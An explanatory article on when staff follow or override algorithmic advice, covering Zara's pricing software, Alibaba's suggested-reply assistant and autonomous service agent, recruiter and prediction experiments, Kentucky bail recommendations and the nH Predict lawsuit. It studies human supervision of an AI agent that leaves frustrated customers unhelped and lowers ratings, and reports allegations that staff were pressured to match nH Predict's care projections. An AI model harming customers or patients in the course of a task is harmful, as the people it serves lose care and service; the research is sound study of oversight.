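These choices fit the rule of thumb that managers had used before. Each week they had worked out how long the stock in each price category would last at the current rate of sale, and cut the price if it would outlast the campaign. But clearing all the stock doesn't always maximise revenue. Suppose a country has 100 coats left and could sell all of them at €20 or 80 at €30. The higher price leaves 20 coats unsold but brings in €2,400 instead of €2,000.

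Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that for every extra week a category's stock would last, managers became about 1 percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation, in both types of country. Managers also made larger changes when stock would last longer. The researchers think stock had more influence than revenue because it was easier to see. The software's screens, modelled on the old weekly reports, still displayed stock and run-out times prominently.

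Zara changed the screens twice. Before the summer 2011 campaign, it added the measure that the software was designed to maximise, which is clearance revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular prices. This had no significant effect on adherence. A year later, Zara added a reference point, showing each manager her own figure for the same product group in the same week of the previous year's campaign. A score of 45 is hard for a manager to interpret unless she can see that she had 52 at the same point last year. After this second change, adherence in franchise countries rose from its 46.4% baseline by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the stores.

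The evidence for this effect is reasonable but not conclusive. Zara made each change for everyone at once, so the researchers had to use countries with company-owned stores as the comparison group, whose managers also saw the new screens. Those managers had helped develop the screens and, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, had begun to consider the revenue measure before it appeared there. Franchise managers started from a lower level and might have caught up anyway. But the researchers adjusted for how many campaigns each country had used the software, and the gap between the two groups hadn't narrowed after the first change.

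The researchers also split franchise managers into quarters by their earlier adherence. Adherence rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter and 5.5 points in the second, stayed the same in the third, and fell by 4.7 points in the highest. The reference point may have helped most among managers who had ignored the software most. But some of this pattern would appear even if the screen had no effect, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

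It is less clear how much money the extra adherence made. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated more often brought in less revenue. Slow-selling stock could explain this pattern, since it reduces revenue and makes managers more likely to deviate. Revenue and adherence both improved between the winter campaigns of 2010 and 2013, but the clothes and the economy had also changed. The pilot is better evidence that the recommendations were worth following.

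### Explanations and workload

Zara's second change helped managers understand how well they were doing. Firms more often try to explain how the software arrived at its recommendation, hoping that staff will accept what they understand. This can have the opposite effect. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many of each product to send to each store. They received recommendations from either a model whose workings they could follow or an opaque one that performed about as well. When they were very uncertain about the right quantity, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the other and made better decisions with it.

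In interviews, the researchers found two possible reasons. Employees who could see how the simpler model worked thought they could see where it had gone wrong, and were too confident about correcting it. They couldn't do this with the opaque model, and they also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The second reason doesn't depend on opacity, since a firm could involve respected colleagues in building a transparent model too. The interviews came after the puzzling result, so they are more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

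In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, explanations together with separate verdicts made people agree more with the advice, including when it was wrong. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of explanation, so neither gives a general rule. A firm should test whether an explanation leads its own staff to follow more of the good recommendations.

The effect of workload is just as hard to predict. At Zara, each additional price category in a product group made managers of company-owned stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate from recommendations and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to, though the franchise result is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers of company-owned stores, who, unlike franchise managers, worked alongside one another at headquarters, may have felt that they had to prove themselves when the work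 got harder.

Zara's pricing rules gave managers another reason to override the software. Once two categories reached the same price, they had to stay at the same price as each other for the rest of the campaign. A busy manager could therefore reduce her future work by cutting one category's price to match another's. The software often recommended keeping the two prices apart, and following it left her with more prices to check the next week.

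Something similar may happen in customer service. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba used an AI assistant less when they were handling more chats at once. Reading and checking a suggestion takes time, even if sending it takes one click. Before a firm decides that its busiest employees distrust the software, it should find out whether following a recommendation saves them effort. IESE Insight advises firms to give managers fewer choices and figures to deal with at once.

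### Being seen to rely on the software

Employees may also reject advice they believe is right because they don't want to look as if they need it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in July 2025 by hiring 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market. Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. After choosing a category for a photograph, they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

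The job paid $10, and about 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20. A human resources specialist would score everyone to help decide who got the offers. In the control group, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. In the other groups, she would also see how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told the workers this, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the AI-assisted task.

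| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers who knew that the specialist would see their reliance on the AI spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch to its answer. If the whole fall in accuracy came from less switching, each avoided switch meant about 0.6 fewer correct answers (2.7 divided by 4.3). Even the control group relied on the AI too little, since accepting every recommendation would have given about 85% accuracy.

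Almog explains the behaviour with a simple model. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in her first answer, κ the AI's chance of being right, and λ the penalty she expects for switching, measured in correct answers. To get the best score, she should switch when

p ≤ κ − λ.

With κ at 0.85 and no penalty, she switches unless she is more than 85% sure of her own answer. If she expects to lose the equivalent of a tenth of a correct answer each time she switches, she keeps her own answer whenever she is more than 75% sure. She then loses accuracy on every image where her confidence is between 75% and 85%. (The model simplifies by giving the AI the same chance of being right whether or not she disagrees with it.)

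The workers' fear of a penalty had some basis. Almog later rehired some of them to rate one another's results, and each rater's pay depended partly on the accuracy of the worker they were matched with. On average, raters penalised a worker slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer.

To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose one quality for the firm to praise in its public feedback. Those whose feedback would also mention their use of AI were more than twice as likely as the control group to choose confidence in their own judgment over effort or skill. However, the instructions had reminded them that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, which may have influenced their choices.

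This is a problem for any firm that measures overrides, because the log it uses to check whether they help also records who relies on the software. Reassurance may not solve it. Almog's workers reacted even though they knew that the specialist should judge them only on accuracy, and telling them that she knew about their good records on the platform didn't help. It would be safer to give supervisors employees' results for appraisals and promotions, but not their individual adherence rates. Almog's freelancers were doing a half-hour job for a stranger, so permanent staff may react less strongly, or more strongly if their careers depend on a supervisor's opinion.

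### Suggested replies in customer support

Customer support provides some of the best workplace evidence on newer AI, because the software records whether an agent sends, edits or ignores each suggested reply. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant to different agents at different times. It was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and suggested replies during live chats. The assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents.

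Agents followed the suggestions more closely over time, and those who followed them most closely gained the most. This doesn't prove that following more suggestions would have helped the others. The assistant may have given some agents better suggestions for the problems they usually handled, which would explain both why they followed more of them and why they gained more.

When software outages interrupted the assistant, agents who had used it remained more productive than they had been before it arrived, particularly those who had followed it closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence that agents had learned from its suggestions. If so, following good advice has a benefit that lasts after the advice stops, which a comparison of individual replies would miss.

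Alibaba's experiment is a stronger test of whether using the suggestions caused the improvement. In January and February 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen customer-service agents, while another 3,045 worked without it. All had been in the job for less than a year. At the start of a chat, the assistant identified the customer's problem and suggested a solution. Agents could send its text unchanged, edit it or ignore it.

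Agents with access to the assistant used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, or 28.7% when the rate is averaged across agents and days. They sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. Nearly 18% of agents never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

Ni and colleagues used the random assignment of access to estimate the effect of using the assistant. Comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading, because agents who had received poor ratings before the experiment used the assistant more, and their ratings might still be lower than other agents' even if it had helped them a great deal. Access raised average use from zero to roughly a quarter of chats. If access affects results only through use, the effect of using the assistant in every chat is about four times the effect of access.

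| Outcome | Effect of access | Estimated effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

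It seems reasonable to assume that access to the assistant affected outcomes only through its use. The suggestions appeared in a separate box, and access had no significant effect on the main outcomes for agents who never used the assistant. So using it probably did speed up service and improve ratings. It didn't make customers less likely to come back with the same problem, perhaps because it gave agents no new powers to solve problems.

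The right-hand column applies to agents who used the assistant because they had access to it, and who could skip suggestions they thought were bad. It doesn't show what would happen if Alibaba made everyone use the assistant all the time, because agents who ignored it might benefit less from using it, or do worse.

The results suggest that some of the best agents would do worse with the assistant. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. In the lowest fifth, agents used the assistant in 39.3% of chats, and access raised their average rating by 0.81 points. In the highest fifth, agents used it in only 18.3% of chats, yet access lowered their average rating by 0.28 points and made customers slightly more likely to return with the same problem. With access, these top agents also took longer to reply and spent more time away from each chat while they dealt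 with others. The researchers think the assistant may have disrupted the way they handled several customers at once, though they describe this part of their evidence as suggestive.

The size of these differences is doubtful. As with adherence at Zara, unusually low or high ratings tend to move back towards the average, with or without an assistant. Comparing agents with and without access inside each fifth should remove this movement. But the five effects average about 0.16 points, almost four times the overall effect of 0.04, if the fourth group's non-significant effect is counted as zero. Either the groups contributed very different numbers of ratings or the comparison didn't completely remove the movement towards the average. This problem is less likely to affect the increase in returning customers because the researchers didn't use that measure to form the groups.

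The most skilled agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study had slightly worse customer conversations when using the assistant, but they followed its suggestions more over time. If a company set every agent the same target for using suggested replies, it would put the most pressure on those who use them least. At Alibaba, these included the agents whom customers already rated most highly.

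## Getting staff to stop bad recommendations

Staff who get used to following good recommendations may stop checking them, and the better the software gets, the less reason they have to check. Suppose the store manager's software proposes 200 orders each morning, and checking one properly takes a minute, or €0.30 of her time. A bad order costs the store €15 on average, and her checks catch 60% of bad orders. If a share *e* of the orders is bad, each check saves, on average,

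e × 60% × €15 = e × €9.

If 10% of the orders are bad, each check saves €0.90 on average, three times what it costs. If only 2% are bad, it saves €0.18, so checking every order loses money. She would also find only one bad order in about 83 checks, so she could easily check orders for an hour without finding any.

Less checking can therefore be sensible. In this example, the store should stop checking every order once fewer than 3.3% of them are bad. But the manager may stop much sooner. If her bonus falls by only a quarter of the store's losses, she gains from checking only when more than 13% of orders are bad. Between 3.3% and 13%, head office wants checks that she has no financial reason to make. It can also be easy to miss, in an average loss of €15, a rare error that costs thousands, such as a price of 1p.

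### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models this problem as a simple hiring decision. A machine estimates the chance that a candidate is good. The recruiter can follow the machine or study the application herself, which always gives the right answer but takes effort *C*. She studies it only if the machine's estimate is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

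Suppose *C* is 0.1 and half the candidates are good. A useless machine always gives an estimate of 50%, so she studies every application and makes no mistakes. She also makes no mistakes with a perfect machine, because she can rely on its estimates without studying any applications. With a machine somewhere in between, she will sometimes see an estimate of 95%, accept the candidate without studying the application, and be wrong one time in 20. Replacing a useless machine with a more accurate one can therefore make hiring less accurate.

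The model exaggerates the problem because it assumes that effort always produces the right answer. Dell'Acqua accepts that with fallible recruiters, accuracy would fall at first as the machine improved, then rise above its starting point. The recruiter also skips an application only when the risk of error matters less to her than the effort of reading it. A firm that valued her time and accuracy as she does would want her to skip it too.

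To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging candidates only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew how accurate theirs were. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

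Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed its advice more often. They were also slightly less accurate. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out the percentages from the paper's regression results:

| AI assistance | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75% | 75.4% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 85% | 74.4% |

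The difference of one percentage point between the two assisted groups could easily be due to chance. It was statistically significant only on a 10-point scale that also included how confident recruiters were. Collins doubts that even this result would replicate, because it only just passes the usual threshold. The instructions also differed in more than the percentage. For example, they described one AI as performing "very well" and the other "well", so it isn't clear what recruiters were reacting to. Collins is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

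Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get better results from lower-quality AI. His experiment doesn't support buying lower-quality AI for this task, because accepting every recommendation from the 85% AI would have beaten both groups by about 10 points. The recruiters who used the 85% AI read less carefully than the other group, but they still overrode far more good advice than bad. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, in which people tended to make results worse when the AI was better at the task than they were.

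The more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the 75% accurate AI and worse with the 85% accurate and perfect versions. Dell'Acqua thinks experienced people rely more on their own judgment however good the software is. That would help if they knew something about the candidates that the AI didn't, but here the recruiters and the AI worked from the same survey data.

### When workers overestimate the software

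Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens when workers get this wrong. Their paper offers a mathematical model, not data. A worker spends a fixed time *t₀* setting up each job, the AI attempts it, and she then spends time *t* reviewing and correcting the result. If the AI succeeds by itself with probability *a* and she has *T* hours in total, the number of successful jobs is

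[1 − (1 − a)e^(−t)] × T / (t₀ + t).

More review makes each job more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer jobs. She chooses *t* using her own estimate of *a*. With an hour of setup per job and 100 hours in total, the formula gives these results:

| AI's success rate | Her estimate of it | Review per job | Jobs attempted | Jobs successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 69 minutes | 47 | 32 |
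| 20% | 20% | 49 minutes | 55 | 36 |
| 50% | 50% | None | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 50% | None | 100 | 20 |

If she estimates the AI's success rate correctly, a better AI always increases the number of jobs she completes successfully. However, the share of jobs that succeed falls from 68% without AI to 50% with the better AI, the same effect as in Dell'Acqua's model. The lower share is acceptable if a failed job only wastes time, but not if it sends a customer the wrong goods. If she thinks an AI with a 20% success rate succeeds half the time, she stops reviewing and completes fewer successful jobs than she would have without it. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox, because giving a somewhat better AI to a worker who overestimates it can lower her total output.

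In the model, underestimating the AI does less damage than overestimating it. The worker reviews too much and gains less from each improvement, but her output never falls as the AI gets better. A firm should therefore be especially careful not to oversell its software. The firm should tell staff how often the software is wrong on the kind of case they handle, and update the figure when the software changes.

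Correct beliefs don't solve the problem of the manager who bears only a quarter of the losses. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 analysis by Bastani and Cachon that found more reliable AI can make it harder to reward people for staying alert. If 98% of recommendations are right, an employee who accepts them all without looking has nearly the same record as one who checks every one.

### Who notices an error

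Employees who check a recommendation may still not recognise that it is bad. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in 2021 with 292 people, most of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants predicted American high-school students' scores on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They chose between a statistical model's prediction and another person's, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the prediction they chose, and others could change it.

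Letting people change the model's predictions raised the share of the time they chose to use it from 66% to 73%. But their changes made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to change the predictions with the largest errors than those with smaller ones, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes.

Even careful participants could have missed the model's largest errors. The model used only the facts that participants could see, so these errors probably concerned students whose scores didn't fit their profiles. If a student with every apparent advantage did badly on the test, the model would have predicted a high score, and that prediction would have seemed right to anyone reading the same profile. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn what kinds of errors the model made.

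Child welfare workers in the United States did better. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of staff who screen calls to a child welfare hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score shown was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

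The most likely reason is that the call workers had independent information from callers. A worker who hears a caller describe a child in immediate danger has reason to doubt a low score. The Zurich students had no comparable information. The call workers were also professionals making real decisions about familiar cases, so information may not account for the whole difference. But before relying on staff to catch errors, a firm can ask what those staff could see or hear that would show a recommendation was wrong. If there is nothing, more training in vigilance is unlikely to help.

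### Supervising an AI agent at Alibaba

An AI agent gives staff less time to notice errors, because it acts while they watch. In May 2024, Alibaba developed one that handles customer-service chats by itself, unlike the assistant in Ni and colleagues' trial, which only suggested replies. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 trial of the agent on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. The data cover 647 workers and 680,676 chats, including chats from the two weeks before the trial.

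For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent on standardised problems while handling their other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled all their chats without it. A supervising worker could take over a chat at any time. Monitoring software also handed her a chat when the problem went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer's messages showed frustration.

| Type of chat | Length | Rating, out of 5 | Customers returning with the same problem within seven days |
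|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the agent (5.8% of chats) | −15% | −0.41 | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Other chats | −2% | +0.09 | No significant change |
| All chats | −3% | No significant change | No significant change |

(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates for chat length as if they were percentages. The figures here and in the next table are converted, which makes a difference for the larger effects.)

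The agent saved time, but customers liked it less. Wang and colleagues say it had little effect on repeat contacts, but this may understate the increase. When they analysed the data by hour instead of by day, repeat contacts rose by a statistically significant 2.5 points for chats suitable for the agent. The agent may therefore have left a few more problems unsolved.

To study takeovers, the researchers took 11,069 chats that the agent had started and matched them with chats that workers in the other group had handled from the beginning. The paired chats had similar customers, workers, problems and opening messages.

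| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed over a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points, weak evidence |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No significant change |

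Taking over worked well for technical problems. The handover usually came early, while the customer was still fairly calm, and the worker could do what the agent couldn't. Customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, although the chat took longer.

Handovers of frustrated customers usually came late in the chat, after the agent had failed them. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after these handovers, compared with 10.0 after technical ones. A language model rated workers as proactive in 44% of these chats, compared with 57% after technical handovers, and its ratings showed that they put less effort into asking questions and offering solutions. Their empathy was about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up because the chats seemed beyond saving, and compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after concluding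 that their efforts make no difference.

That may be part of the explanation, but one message fewer seems too small a change to lower ratings by almost a full point. A worker who joins late may also have less left to say. A bigger problem is that the researchers matched chats using only what they knew at the start of each one. All the customers in the agent's chats in this group later became frustrated, but many of the matched customers never did. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a human worker a low rating too, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the agent or the late handover did, or whether these customers would have been even unhappier if nobody had taken over.

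The chats that nobody took over deserve at least as much attention, because there were so many of them that they account for well over half of the fall in ratings across the four groups. Customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the agent communicated. If they are right, there was often no error for a supervisor to stop, and improving how the agent communicates would help more than making workers more alert.

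### Could pay explain the low effort?

Alibaba paid its workers a set amount per chat. For chats unsuitable for the agent, it multiplied that amount by a bonus based on service quality. For suitable chats, pay depended only on the number of chats, whether the agent or the worker handled them. A worker who took over one of these chats therefore did more work for the same pay, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus for doing it well.

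This gives workers a reason to neglect the agent's chats, especially long ones with angry customers. It could also explain why workers with the agent switched away from their other chats less often and received better ratings for them. Wang and colleagues think the agent freed up workers' attention, but workers may also have focused on the chats where good ratings raised their pay.

Pay can't be the only reason, because workers put normal effort into technical problems the software handed over, and the same pay rule applied to those chats. Perhaps they were willing to do some unpaid work when they expected it to succeed, but not when the customer was already angry. The study doesn't test this, but Alibaba could by paying the quality bonus on the agent's chats to a random half of its workers and comparing what the two groups do after a handover.

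### Changing how staff check

Besides pay, a firm can change when staff see a recommendation, what they see with it, how many cases they check and how early they take over.

Asking employees to judge before they see the recommendation should make them less likely to adopt its errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes the opposite arrangement in Catalonia, where officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They see its assessment first and then confirm or change it without recording their own, which may anchor their judgment. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although that doesn't show how many of its errors they miss.

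Employees who judge a case before seeing the recommendation also hold on to their own errors. Almog's freelancers classified each photograph first, then switched to the AI's answer too rarely. Judging first also adds time to every case, so it makes most sense for a few expensive decisions or a random sample of routine ones. In the random sample, the employee's independent answers also help the firm estimate what her judgment adds.

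Showing staff how uncertain the software is could direct their attention to the right cases. The admissions trial by Lee and colleagues didn't test this idea, because it didn't show officers when its two models disagreed. In the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective American university, officers saw one score, from 1 to 10, with each of 19,545 applications. The researchers had trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data, and they randomly chose which model's score officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

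When the two models scored an applicant differently, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to +1.1). Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. The average effect was small in absolute terms, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect at the top of the interval would raise admissions by roughly a quarter. If officers did resist arbitrary differences in the score, a likely reason is again that they had independent information, since they read recommendation letters that neither model had. They may also have largely ignored the score, even when it was useful.

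A general warning about uncertainty probably isn't enough. According to the instructions Collins quotes, Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the AI's mistakes concerned candidates who were "close calls", but not which candidates those were. Labelling each doubtful case would be more useful, though it wouldn't catch an error the software makes with high confidence, such as an order based on a stock record nobody has corrected.

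Staff could check recommendations better if they had fewer to review. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If staff rush through all 1,000 and catch 30% of the errors, they stop six. If a filter instead picks out 100 recommendations that include 12 of the errors, about one in eight of the cases staff review is wrong, compared with one in 50 before. If they then have time to check properly and catch 70% of those errors, they stop about eight with a tenth of the checks. The gain depends on both the filter and more careful checking. If staff still caught only 30%, they would stop fewer than four. They should also review a small random sample of the other 900, because the eight errors there would otherwise go unnoticed.

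Wang and colleagues emphasise earlier handover as the remedy. When workers decided to step in themselves, they tended to do so early, and ratings fell by 0.52 points, compared with 0.93 when the software handed over a frustrated customer. But workers may have chosen customers they thought they could help, so timing may not explain the difference. A firm could test this by making its frustration alarm more sensitive for a random half of chats. It should also measure the time lost, since a more sensitive alarm will interrupt some chats that the agent would have finished in about half the usual time.

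Wang and colleagues also consider having specialists do the supervising, since they might notice trouble sooner. They warn that specialists could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and burn out from dealing with one angry customer after another. The trial didn't compare the two arrangements.

### Testing staff with planted errors

A firm can measure how many bad recommendations its staff stop by planting some. Suppose head office slips 40 wrong orders into the thousands that its store managers see over a few months, and they catch 22. That is 55%, with a standard error of

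√(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 0.079,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 70%. If the software makes 200 real errors in the same period and managers catch these at the same rate, about 90 get through, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 120. Head office can multiply that by the average cost of an error to decide how much a better check would be worth.

Forty planted errors are enough to show that managers miss a lot, but not to measure small improvements. If a new screen raised the number caught from 22 to 30 out of 40, the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Estimating the share caught to within five percentage points would take about 380 planted errors. The confidence interval will understate the uncertainty if a few managers handle most of the planted orders, since one careful manager may catch nearly all of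 hers.

The test should include good recommendations too. If managers change 22 of 40 bad orders and 6 of 40 good ones, they can tell bad orders from good ones fairly well. If they change 22 of each, they catch errors only because they override so often.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones in kind and frequency. Managers will catch an order for 4,000 cases of water more easily than an order for 60 when the store needs 40. If every fifth order is wrong, they will check much more carefully than usual. The software's past mistakes are a good source of errors to plant. To test whether managers use their local knowledge, head office could leave the order at 40 on a day when it knows about the football match and see which managers increase the order.

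If a manager accepts a planted order, the system must stop it before it reaches the supplier. Head office should tell managers in advance that it runs these tests, but not when. After each test, it should ask managers who accepted the bad order whether they had noticed anything wrong, because a manager may spot an error and still let it through if she expects a penalty for overriding.

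## Giving staff real authority to override

A firm can leave managers' right to override in its written policy and still make it worthless if managers fear a penalty for using it. A manager who spots a bad order may then let it through.

The most direct way to take away managers' authority to override is to set an adherence target. Suppose the software is right on 75 of 100 orders and head office tells managers to follow at least 90% of its recommendations. A manager can then change at most ten orders. Even if she identifies all 25 bad ones, she has to let 15 of them through or miss her target. A target of 75% would let her correct every bad order in an average month, but not in a month when a faulty stock record makes half the recommendations wrong.

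Too little time can have the same effect. Checking 200 orders at a minute each takes three hours and 20 minutes, so a manager with half an hour before the shop opens can check 30. She is free to override the other 170, but she has no basis for doing so.

She may also expect more blame for an override that fails than for a recommendation that fails. Let *q* be her confidence that her own figure is better than the software's. Let *B_o* be the blame she expects if she overrides and is wrong, and *B_r* the blame if she follows the software and it is wrong. If she only wants to avoid blame, she overrides when (1 − *q*)*B_o* is less than *q* × *B_r*, which means

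q > B_o / (B_o + B_r).

If an employee is blamed equally for a failed override and for following a wrong recommendation, she overrides whenever she is more than 50% sure the recommendation is wrong. If a failed override brings three times as much blame, she has to be more than 75% sure. Between 50% and 75%, she follows recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong. If her confidence is justified and both mistakes cost the firm the same, the firm loses money on these decisions.

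### How a recommendation shields the person who follows it

This incentive is hard to observe in business data because software usually gives employees a prediction and a recommendation together. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case where the two came separately, among bail judges in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013.

The judges already received a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. They received no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the predictions didn't change. If judges used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

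The effect was large. Lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, relative to the trend for high-risk cases. Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, subtracting the gap that existed there before June 2011 because other things also differed at the cut-off. The relative increase was again about 50%.

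Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame for mistakes. If a judge follows the recommendation and releases someone who then commits a violent crime, part of the blame goes to the state legislature, which designed the recommendations. A judge who departs from the recommendation and is wrong has no such protection, and may look worse than if there had been no recommendation.

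Albright's explanation is less certain than the effect because the study measured judges' decisions and did not measure blame. Judges may also have read the recommendation as an instruction from the legislature, or found it a convenient default. But the variation among judges fits Albright's account. Those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation, so Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical risk scores. Albright suggests that a recommendation offers less political protection in more racially mixed places.

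If that is right, the same written policy can give two employees different amounts of freedom, depending on who will judge their mistakes. A store manager whose area manager asks about every failed override, but never about a failed recommendation, will learn to follow the software. Head office can reduce this difference by asking about a sample of both kinds of failure.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

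A lawsuit in Minnesota alleges much harsher pressure on staff, though no court has yet decided whether the pressure existed. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the large American insurer UnitedHealth Group, uses software called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their heirs sued in November 2023. The patients had been members of Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

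Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the projections, whether or not a patient needed more care. The complaint bases this on reporting by the health news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT attributed the 1% goal to internal documents. The company denies both allegations in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

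If the target existed, it would have left staff very little discretion. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average instead of to each patient, 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days would have shared only ten extra days. An employee who approved two more weeks for one patient would have had to keep other patients' stays shorter than predicted.

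UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physiotherapists, are allowed to approve care but not to deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company says the directors review each patient individually and never rely on nH Predict to deny care. Coordinators use the software to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review a case, but the company says they set the review dates by their own clinical judgment.

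Even if this account is accurate, it doesn't settle the allegation about targets. A coordinator under pressure to match the prediction could refer a patient earlier or more readily, and the physician would then see a case that might otherwise not have reached her. Whether coordinators felt such pressure depends on how the company assessed and paid them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) is therefore relevant to whether staff had real authority to override the prediction. In March, the magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay. She left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

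The court's order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth introduced naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the software, so the increase doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

The other figure, the "90% error rate" in the complaint, is based on the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be much lower. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but its source for that number covers a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers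 in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. About a tenth of the denials were therefore reversed, and nobody knows how many of the rest should have been.

The case is still at an early stage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, recorded in a *Scheduling Order* (2026), the magistrate judge allowed the company to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. When the company filed its amended answer three days later, the court had not certified a class, so the case still formally covered only the named plaintiffs.

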